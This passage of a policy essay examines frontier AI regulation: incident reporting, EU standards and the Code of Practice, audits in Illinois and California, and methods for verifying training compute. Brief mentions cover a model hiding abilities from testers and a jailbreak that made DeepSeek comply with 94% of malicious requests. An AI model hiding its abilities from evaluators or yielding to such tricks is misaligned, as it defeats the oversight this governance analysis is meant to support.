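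Arnold and Llerena suggest other ways to limit the burden. If rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident, a company could send a simple notice first and give details once the incident is over, or sooner if officials ask. The law could also let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody is punished for finding faults. In return, they want the duty to cover surprising events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if nobody has been hurt. The Medicare access would qualify. Reporting would take little work, since the existing forms require little more than a date and a short explanation.

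### Unverified claims

A published test result is only as reliable as the test, which the company usually runs itself. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that used a poor test and honestly believed the result has probably not broken this rule.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. Publicity may matter more to a large developer than either fine, but it depends on someone noticing the error.

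Bommasani and colleagues recommend independent evaluation alongside disclosure. SB 53 adopted only part of this, because a developer has to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't have to give them any particular access. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In New York, a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems and help review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. California's approach will depend more on trust than on verification until outsiders can examine the underlying tests and logs.

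## The case for technical standards and outside audits

An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could check whether the company assigned the risk tiers it had promised for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but not whether the tests behind those tiers were good enough, because nobody has agreed on a standard for judging them. Supporters of technical standards want engineers to define that standard, and supporters of audits want someone independent to check that the company did the work.

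### From a duty to a test

European law bans toys for children under three if they have small parts that could choke a child. That rule alone would leave manufacturers and inspectors to argue over which parts are too small. The harmonised standard for toys therefore specifies a test cylinder 31.7 millimetres across. A toy fails if a loose part fits entirely inside the cylinder, and any laboratory will get the same result.

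The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but it does not specify a standard test. Suppose two companies want to know whether their models could help someone make a pathogen. One gives its model 200 multiple-choice questions in an afternoon. The other spends three months watching novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help. Both can truthfully report that they assessed the risk. An official who considers the quiz inadequate has no agreed standard to cite and would have to persuade a court from first principles.

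A standard could specify the kind of test, how hard testers must try to get a dangerous answer, and which results would require more safeguards. Even then, a company might omit from its published summary the trials in which novices using its model did best. An auditor could compare the summary with the raw results, which readers of the summary can't see.

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have set "essential requirements" in legislation and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission explained this division in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions.

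### How Europe makes a harmonised standard

The process starts when the Commission sends a formal request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. The two organisations had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts write the drafts in working groups. Seven Commission officials, registered as observers, explain the law and warn of problems but don't draft or vote.

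A finished draft goes to public enquiry. According to the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the national bodies run the consultations in their own countries and vote on the draft. The committee normally revises the text in response to comments, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. After publication, the Commission checks whether the standard properly covers the legal requirements and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. National bodies also have to adopt the standard and remove any conflicting standards of their own, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* (2024).

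Citation gives the standard legal effect by creating a presumption of conformity. Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. If the company follows the cited standard on quality management, regulators presume that it meets the Act's article on quality management unless they have evidence that it doesn't. The presumption covers only that article, so regulators can still ask the company to prove that its rankings are accurate. The company may also demonstrate compliance without following the standard, though this usually takes more work.

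A cited standard can still lose its status if the European Parliament or a member state formally objects. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Late standards and the new dates

The Commission sent its first request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the two standards bodies missed this deadline and a second one in August 2025. They had warned in spring 2025 that the work would probably run into 2026, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*.

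High-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies faced having to comply without the standards meant to explain how. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that the delay was meant to allow standards and guidelines to be ready first and was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Parliament and the member states agreed, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties had been due to apply.

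The duties for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The new law also requires the Commission to request standards that would let product makers satisfy the AI Act and their sector's rules together.

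Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, counts 18 finished documents from the joint committee and 35 in progress. One of the finished standards sets out what a professional AI ethicist should know. Most of the standards a company would need to meet the high-risk rules were still drafts.

| Subject | Latest recorded stage | Forecast publication |
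|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Cited on 14 October 2026 | Published July 2026 |
| Risk management | Public enquiry, May 2026 | No date given |
| Cybersecurity | Public enquiry, May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| Logging | Public enquiry, May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |
| Bias, datasets, conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 | No date given |

CEN-CENELEC's logging draft, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), reached enquiry about fifteen months after its due date, according to its catalogue entry. The cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), reached the same stage eight months late.

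Further delays could cause the same problem again. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July and its citation to 14 October, a gap of three months. If the logging standard comes out on schedule and the Commission takes as long to cite it, companies will have about three months to use it before the first high-risk duties apply.

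All of this work concerns high-risk systems. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models, so a company that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP has no harmonised standard to follow for its systemic-risk duties.

### The Code of Practice

For those models, the EU uses the Code of Practice instead. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and national authorities. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission released the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the longer chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk.

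A company that signs the safety chapter promises to assess a model's systemic risks before each major release. It first identifies the risks, which must include cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It writes scenarios of how each could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with limits it set in advance. If a risk exceeds its limit, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. The AI Office receives the company's safety framework and a report on each model, but the public sees summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk.

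Companies choose their own limits. Having to set them in advance stops a company from relaxing a limit because a model is due for release next week, but one company can still tolerate a danger that another would not.

The commitment on outside assessment changed considerably between drafts. Under the November 2024 draft, signatories were to ensure independent expert assessment of risks and safeguards throughout a model's life "as appropriate", which let companies decide when it was appropriate. The March 2025 draft called for an outside assessment of systemic risk, including tests of the model, before release unless an exemption applied. The final text keeps the timing but calls only for outside evaluation of the model. This is narrower than a risk assessment, which would also cover whether the company's safeguards and security were adequate.

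The final text exempts a company from outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already gone through the Code's process, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption will mostly help with a company's own later models, because a company needs details of the earlier model to show similarity, and competitors rarely publish them. The second will become harder to use as the number of qualified evaluators grows.

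OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign. The Act's duties apply to all of these companies whether or not they signed, so a company that refuses has to show in some other way that it complies.

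The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but according to the European Parliament's timeline, only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, but if the AI Office disagrees, the company can't rely on the stronger protection that EN 18286 gives the maker of hiring software.

### Management standards and tests with a pass mark

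Most existing AI standards describe how a company should organise its work, rather than setting a test that a product passes or fails, such as whether a toy part fits inside a cylinder. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. To be certified, a company needs an AI policy, people responsible for it, a way of assessing risks, internal audits and a routine for correcting faults. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company has to justify any it leaves out. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified.

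An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing risk and uses it. It does not rate the company's models, so two companies that accept very different levels of risk could both hold one. EN 18286 is the same kind of standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard's subject as governance, control over a system's life cycle, documentation and consistency. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 follows the AI Act's list of what a quality management system must contain.

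The American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is voluntary, and nobody issues certificates for it. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank using it when buying a chatbot would put someone in charge, list the people the chatbot could harm, choose ways to measure those harms, and then decide what to fix first. NIST deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

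CAISI, which is part of NIST, works on the tests themselves. In 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Another laboratory could repeat that test, but CAISI did not set a failing score, so an inspector couldn't have used the result to keep a model off the market.

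International standards for testing AI are further behind. Portail Qualité's data sheet lists ISO/IEC 42001 and a 2025 standard for the firms that certify against it as published, but a series on testing AI is still in development. A Californian developer describing how it incorporates standards, as SB 53 requires, could therefore cite both ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework without committing to any particular test result.

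### Audits in Illinois and California

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois duty to hire an outside auditor begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. If a company's revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2028, it qualifies at the start of 2029 and has to begin its annual audits around 1 April.

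The auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act and examines its internal controls, the procedures meant to keep it compliant. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must look for material gaps. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

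Cooley (2026) sees outside audits as a possible next phase of AI regulation, in which governments stop relying on companies' own reports. The firm compares this approach to the EU's Digital Services Act, which already makes the largest online platforms pay for yearly audits.

Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, focus on the auditors. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. That protection gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Charlie Bullock raised the same concern about the self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's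 draft bill.

### What an auditor could check today

An auditor can already verify a good deal about a company's conduct, but much less about how dangerous its models are.

| What the company claims | What the auditor could examine | Is there an agreed measure? |
|---|---|---|
| It reviewed its framework this year | Dated documents | Yes |
| It ran the promised tests before release | Test logs and release records | Yes, if the framework names the tests |
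| Outsiders can't steal the weights | Access records, attempted break-ins | In part: general security standards exist |
| The model gives little help with biological weapons | Quizzes, expert probing, laboratory trials | No agreed score |
| The model isn't hiding abilities from testers | Experiments designed to expose them | No |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The company's reasoning | No |

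The Illinois audit mainly covers claims like the first two. Suppose a framework says that the company will test each model on ten simulated cyberattacks before release and hold the model back if it completes more than three. The auditor finds that the company released a model on 4 March and ran the test on 9 March. The company has clearly breached its framework, and the auditor can establish this without making any judgment about cybersecurity.

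A company with a vague framework may be able to pass an audit by producing the minutes of one meeting, so an annual audit could add to the pressure on companies to promise less. The best remedy is a standard that specifies the minimum content of a framework, so the auditor has something definite to check. The duty to examine internal controls helps somewhat, since an auditor could report that nobody at the company was responsible for acting on the test results.

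Outside checks also can't resolve disputes about what a test result means. An auditor could confirm that METR had calculated all three of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol correctly and still have no basis for choosing between 11 hours and more than 270 hours.

### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. According to Carahsoft's summary, the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. That would rule out owning its shares, but the fee itself creates an interest. The problem is worse in a small market, because if there are only five to ten frontier firms, an audit practice might have two of them as clients and lose half its income if it offends one.

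A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to make audits more honest. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that auditors under the usual system reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

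Illinois could copy most of this by charging developers a levy and assigning auditors itself. The Digital Services Act is milder. It lets platforms choose their auditor, but the auditor can't have sold them related services in the previous year, can't audit the same platform for more than ten years running and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

Repeat measurements would be harder to copy. They worked in Gujarat partly because a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney. With AI, an official could recheck whether a developer ran a test on a certain date, but not whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Better payment rules would make auditors more honest but would not fill the gaps in what they can measure.

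Expertise is scarce too. By the time the Carnegie report on SB 53 that Ziosi co-wrote was published, one contributor had moved to the state's emergency services office, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI, which shows how small the field is. An auditor will often know the people being audited, or hope to work with them. A waiting period before an auditor can join a client would help, but it would also shrink the pool of auditors.

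### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that Europe's standards bodies are "heavily skewed towards the tech industry" and that companies are therefore writing the rules for their own products. Unlike large firms, charities and small businesses often can't afford to send engineers to meetings for years.

Outsiders cannot easily check the balance. When the group asked for the affiliations of the joint committee's experts, the European Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. The group then complained to the Ombudsman. In an April 2026 letter about a *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman told the Commission that important issues remained, including the lack of public access to agendas and minutes. Europe's highest court has held that harmonised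 standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing the finished texts. It has not decided whether the same applies to the documents used to prepare them.

The standards bodies reply that participation in this committee has been the widest ever in European AI standardisation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) also follows the work, and its *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) informs groups outside industry about drafts and consultations. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and about a dozen officials went through all the drafts together in February 2025.

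That review checks whether a standard covers what the law requires. It is a weaker check on industry influence, because the Commission says it can't interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. How much that influence matters depends on the subject. Engineers from large companies are well placed to decide what a log file should record, but they have no special authority to decide how much bias in a hiring tool is tolerable. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that technical standards will answer legal and political questions of this kind. Legislators could make those decisions themselves and leave the committee to work out how to measure the result. Publishing the experts' affiliations would be an easy first step.

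### Standards written too early

A standard can also give legal protection to methods that turn out to be poor. The rush to finish the European standards increases this risk. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes measures the two bodies adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts would complete the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well at public enquiry could skip the formal vote. If it skipped the vote, the committee would leave the enquiry comments for the next version.

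Suppose a researcher uses the enquiry to show that a recommended test misses a common failure. If the draft skips the vote, the first edition will include the test anyway. A company that uses the test could then benefit from the presumption of conformity until a corrected edition replaces the first, which might take years.

CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and say the committee will start work on the next version immediately after publication. The Commission can also refuse to cite a faulty standard. Waiting also harms job applicants, who have already lost sixteen months of legal protection while the committee worked. An imperfect standard for hiring software seems better than another postponement, because the main ways such software fails are well known and won't change much before the next edition.

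The objection is stronger for frontier models, whose abilities can outgrow a test within months. A standard that fixed a score on METR's current tasks could be useless before the national bodies finished voting on it. Requirements to test before release, keep the raw results and set limits in advance should last much longer. A committee could put those requirements in the main text and list the tests in an annex, each with an expiry date. Companies would then lose the presumption for any test that nobody had renewed.

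## The case for checking compute without relying on the developer

Every compute threshold in force relies on a figure the developer reports, with no independent technical check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no technical means of confirming that developers had disclosed all their large training runs. Auditors who check a company's safety practices don't provide an independent check either, because they also start from the company's records.

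Self-reporting may be enough for a law that mainly makes companies publish documents, but it is much weaker support for a strict limit. Suppose two rival countries agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If one cheats, the other falls behind because it kept its word, and may not find out until the rival's model is in use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may refuse to limit themselves unless they can check on each other. Barnett accepts that a government relying on legal liability or company reports has less need to monitor chips, but thinks one that wants to slow or stop training with high confidence must monitor them.

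Baker and colleagues divide the problem in two. An inspector has to establish that the operator has described its declared computing accurately and that it is not doing undeclared computing elsewhere. Even perfect records from one data centre prove very little if the operator has another that nobody knows about.

### Shavit's proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an early design that tackles both problems. Each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in its memory and record a hash of them, a short code that anyone with the same weights can reproduce but nobody can turn back into the weights. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Governments would maintain a directory of who owns each specialised chip.

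Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory, read the hashes and ask the developer for the transcripts that account for them. They would catch a developer that couldn't produce a matching transcript or that produced one showing a forbidden run.

Inspectors need only a sample because a large run uses many chips. If a share q of an operator's chips holds evidence of the run, and an inspector checks s chips at random, the chance of finding nothing is

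(1 − q)^s

If an operator with 100,000 H100s uses about 4,000 of them at full speed for a year on a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 4% of its chips will hold evidence of the run. Checking 60 chips over the year then leaves only about a 10% chance of missing it. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 300 chips, and the inspector would have to check roughly 770 for the same odds. For a run the size of GPT-3's, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the inspector would have to check 24,000, almost a quarter of the operator's stock. The method therefore suits high limits much better than low ones. It is also imprecise near the limit, since Shavit promises to catch only runs that use at least twice the permitted compute. A regulator could compensate by setting the trigger at half the real limit.

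Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. His estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), a review of treaty proposals, cites a world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If those average the speed of an H100, the same formula gives about 156 inspectors. Staffing is therefore a smaller obstacle than the conditions the estimate depends on, none of which is met yet: chips that keep trustworthy logs, a complete directory and someone who can tell a real transcript from a fake.

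### Checks that use existing equipment

The table runs from the least intrusive check to the most. Its last column mostly follows the April review.

| Check | What it measures | Who sees the data | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and job records | Chip hours, invoices, what each job ran | The developer, and officials on request | Whether the reported total fits the computing used | Usable now |
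| Cloud reports | Customers' identities and chip hours | The cloud company, then officials | That a customer has used enough for a large run | Records exist; wider identity checks are close |
| Power and chip inventories | Electricity use; number, owner and location of chips | Utilities and data-centre operators, then officials | That a large cluster exists and is running | Rough checks now; chip registries and location checks are close |
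| On-site inspection | Serial numbers and working machines | Inspectors | That declared chips are where they should be | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| Signed chip logs | Operations, or snapshots of weights | Inspectors, often only as hashes | What a chip was doing at given times | Needs research |
| Verified training runs | Transcripts and partial reruns | A computer both sides trust | That the declared run produced the model | Needs research |

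Regulators can start by checking a developer's report against its records, but the developer writes some of those records itself. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, while its invoices show 20 million H100 hours. By the chip-hours method of counting, the report is right only if the chips averaged 11% of their peak speed or spent much of their time on other work. Job records could show which explanation is correct, but the developer produces them, and a company that owns its chips has no outside invoice for their use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates a similar check on export paperwork as low in effectiveness, partly because companies can forge documents.

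A cloud company is a more independent source than the developer, because it keeps its own records of the type and number of chips each customer uses, how they are connected and how much power they draw. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100 hours at 35% utilisation, so a regulator could ask to be notified when a customer passes 20 million. Software can also classify jobs from signals such as power and network traffic, and the April review cites 95% accuracy at recognising AI training across ten model designs. That result comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their jobs.

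Reports from cloud providers have two large gaps. They leave out companies that train on their own machines, and each provider sees only the computing a customer does on its service. Someone would have to combine the providers' totals for each customer, which raises questions about privacy and commercial secrecy even when every customer is honest.

Electricity use is harder to hide than paperwork. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts continuously, but the meter reading alone doesn't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden computation power readings can rule out on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, readings alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to the machine's full capacity over the period. When the inspector could also rerun the declared work under the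 tightest conditions they considered, the figure fell to about 6% of that capacity.

For a cluster capable of 10^26 operations in three months, 6% is 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold. A power meter is therefore useful mainly as part of a system in which inspectors can reproduce the computations the operator says it ran.

Chip inventories show who could carry out a large training run, but not who has done so. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, though the project that did this looked only for large sites.

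Officials could also check where a chip is by sending it a coded challenge from servers at known locations and timing the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The April review cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could introduce these checks within about a year, and rate them as highly effective and not invasive.

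### Inspectors on site

An inspector can compare serial numbers with the inventory and test whether the machines work, which can expose replicas. A 2026 indictment described by Avellar and Grunewald alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that used non-working replicas to satisfy inspectors after the real servers had gone. Avellar and Grunewald rate physical inspection as highly effective but costly, and would reserve it for risky exports or cases where a cheaper check has found something odd. They also suggest asking customers at short notice to return a randomly chosen chip.

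A successful inspection proves that the chips are present and working, but it doesn't show what they computed last month. For that, inspectors would need equipment that keeps recording after they leave. Baker and colleagues describe devices that intercept the data passing between chips, which engineers could fit to some existing machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement that records traffic between the whole cluster and the outside world. Inspectors could compare these records with the operator's account, but they would need other methods to find undeclared chips.

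People can also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three layers of verification, and consider them the most ready to use because they need no new technology. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A violation is more likely to be discovered if the training run involves hundreds of engineers than if a small, carefully chosen team can manage it.

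### Evidence from the chips

Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and communication between chips. Engineers designed them to find faults, so they aren't secure against an owner who tries to falsify the readings. One proposed replacement is a separate guarantee processor inside a sealed case. It would monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip and keep a count of operations, signed so that an inspector could confirm which device produced it. Nobody has yet built and tested such a system to the standard a treaty would need.

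The April review proposes holding the logs to the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering need not be impossible but should leave evidence that someone can find later. Physically altering thousands of chips without leaving a trace would be extremely expensive, even for a government. A hidden fault introduced at the factory is a greater danger because it could affect every chip in a production run.

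Another difficulty with Shavit's snapshots is that scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and it is hard to identify on the chip which jobs count as AI training. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, so the inspector's assurance would cover only the rest.

### Proving that a run produced a model

A snapshot is of little use unless the inspector can connect it to a training history. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, and small hardware variations would make the result drift. Shavit adapts a method called proof-of-learning, in which the developer supplies versions of the model saved at intervals during training. The inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring versions, repeats the training between them and checks that the result is close to the later version. If the run is divided into 2,000 equal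 segments, repeating 20 of them takes 1% of the original compute.

Forgery is the unsolved problem. Researchers have already produced false training histories that passed the original test, and Shavit's version has to resist a developer that knows the true history and may spend more on a fake one than the training itself cost. He suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before a run begins, when they can't know which weights the chips will record. Committing to data in advance is harder with reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during the run.

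Cryptographers hope to replace the repeated training with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving the full training process this way is too computationally demanding to be practical for large language models. Its method proves only that a fixed model reaches a stated score on its training objective for given text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the covered operations took 131 seconds, and verifying the proof took less than half a second.

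The computation needed for that proof doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model, which makes the proof practical. For the same reason, it can't show whether the developer used 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP in training. It could support a law based on performance better than one based on compute.

### Limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight international proposals, four of which specify compute limits. One of the four, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposes a "pause button" designed to stop dangerous training before it happens. The others are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which Barnett uses as his model.

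| Proposal | Training banned above | Oversight begins at | Limits on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP, monitored | Monitoring from 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No lower figure | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, licensed | Licence from 10^17 FLOP per second; ban above 10^19 |
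| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, licensed | Licence from 10^18 FLOP per second; ban above 10^20 |

All four are meant to prevent a catastrophe, yet the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. Much of the difference seems to come from how much new training each would still allow. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so a limit of 10^24 would end new training near the frontier. Barnett wants a limit of this kind to rule out even models that could help build a dangerous successor, or that someone could modify into one. A limit of 10^27, twice the largest run Epoch AI knows of, would allow current models under licence but stop developers from going much further.

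The margin for better algorithms also matters. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, algorithmic progress closes a thousandfold gap in a little over six years. At 60-fold a year, the fastest rate Barnett cites, it takes about 20 months. Someone who expects rapid progress, or thinks governments will be slow to revise a treaty, has good reason to start with a low threshold.

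Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise their compute ceiling using broad capability tests. They don't trust tests of dangerous abilities to trigger a ban, because those tests can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. If a new model matched the best existing scores on the broad tests with half the compute, the panel would have grounds to halve the ceiling. They also want a large safety margin, because the tests are imprecise. None of these arguments yields an exact number, since nobody has measured the least compute that could produce a catastrophically dangerous model.

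Banning training above a lower compute threshold gives more protection against efficient training but is much harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites with at least about 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but 1,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Enforcing a 10^24 limit would therefore require knowing where almost all the chips were from the start, while enforcement of a 10^27 limit could concentrate on large sites.

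### Secrecy, cost and control

Developers have good reason to withhold their weights and training data from inspectors, since a rival could copy them. Shavit would initially give inspectors only hashes. The full transcript would go to a small cluster with no outside connection that both sides trusted. The cluster would rerun the chosen segments and report only whether the developer had passed. This would protect most of the developer's secrets, but two hostile governments would first have to agree that neither had tampered with the cluster.

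Checking a training run costs money because it involves pausing chips to take snapshots, storing versions of the model that may each fill terabytes, and repeating parts of the training. Shavit compares overheads of 1% and 20% to show how much they affect a developer's willingness to cooperate. On a run with $70 million of chip time, those overheads would be $700,000 and $14 million. Export officials are also short of money, so Avellar and Grunewald want private auditors, accredited by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, to do much of the checking, but no accreditation scheme exists.

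Some proposals go beyond monitoring and let an authority disable chips remotely. Countries that import chips would then need permission to use them from the few countries that make them, above all the United States. An authoritarian government could also use a chip registry or a shutdown power against researchers it disliked. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action and limiting oversight to operations that use thousands of chips for months. These safeguards help, but chip-importing countries would still have to trust whoever controlled the shutdown mechanism. A regulator that only wants to verify compute totals can avoid much of this objection by leaving out remote shutdown.

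### Chips already sold and training at many small sites

Any system for checking compute that depends on new chips will start with many older chips already in circulation. In 2023 Shavit warned that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his proposal needed. Koopmanschap and Barten think that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. At full speed, a million H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in less than two weeks. This is an upper bound rather than a likely case, because gathering that many chips in one hidden place would be very difficult. Barnett adds that governments may refuse to open military data centres, or may stockpile chips before a treaty begins.

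Old chips matter less as faster ones replace them, and engineers could attach external monitoring devices to some of the old ones. But these devices help only with chips that inspectors can find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous models become cheaper to train, the search for hidden computing will fail before other parts of a treaty do.

Training spread over many small sites makes the search harder still, because no site has to look like a large data centre. The April review reports that start-ups have pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Training such a model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. It is unclear whether the approach can keep up with frontier training. For now, it is a bigger problem for enforcing a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP than for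 enforcing the American threshold of 10^26. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or capping the memory of unmonitored ones, but either step would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under surveillance.

### What a regulator could use now

A domestic regulator with suitable legal powers could already demand chip inventories and records of computing jobs, compare them with cloud bills and electricity use, and send inspectors when the figures didn't match. It could also interview staff and protect those who reveal that their company reported a false total. These checks wouldn't give the certainty that a rival state would want, but a company with offices, bank accounts and hundreds of employees within the regulator's reach has far more to lose from lying than a foreign government does. Identity checks on large cloud customers and remote location checks on chips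 could follow soon, without a new generation of hardware.

Reliable operation counts and signed logs mostly require new chips or new equipment alongside the chips, and verifying training runs also requires further research. A worldwide ownership directory, cross-border inspections and clusters that rival states both trust require an international agreement.

How much technology an agreement needs also depends on what it allows. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors can always cut the power to chips in a monitored building as a last resort. A treaty that shuts down known chips can therefore begin with existing tools. A treaty that lets companies keep running models and training small ones needs much better evidence of what each chip is doing.

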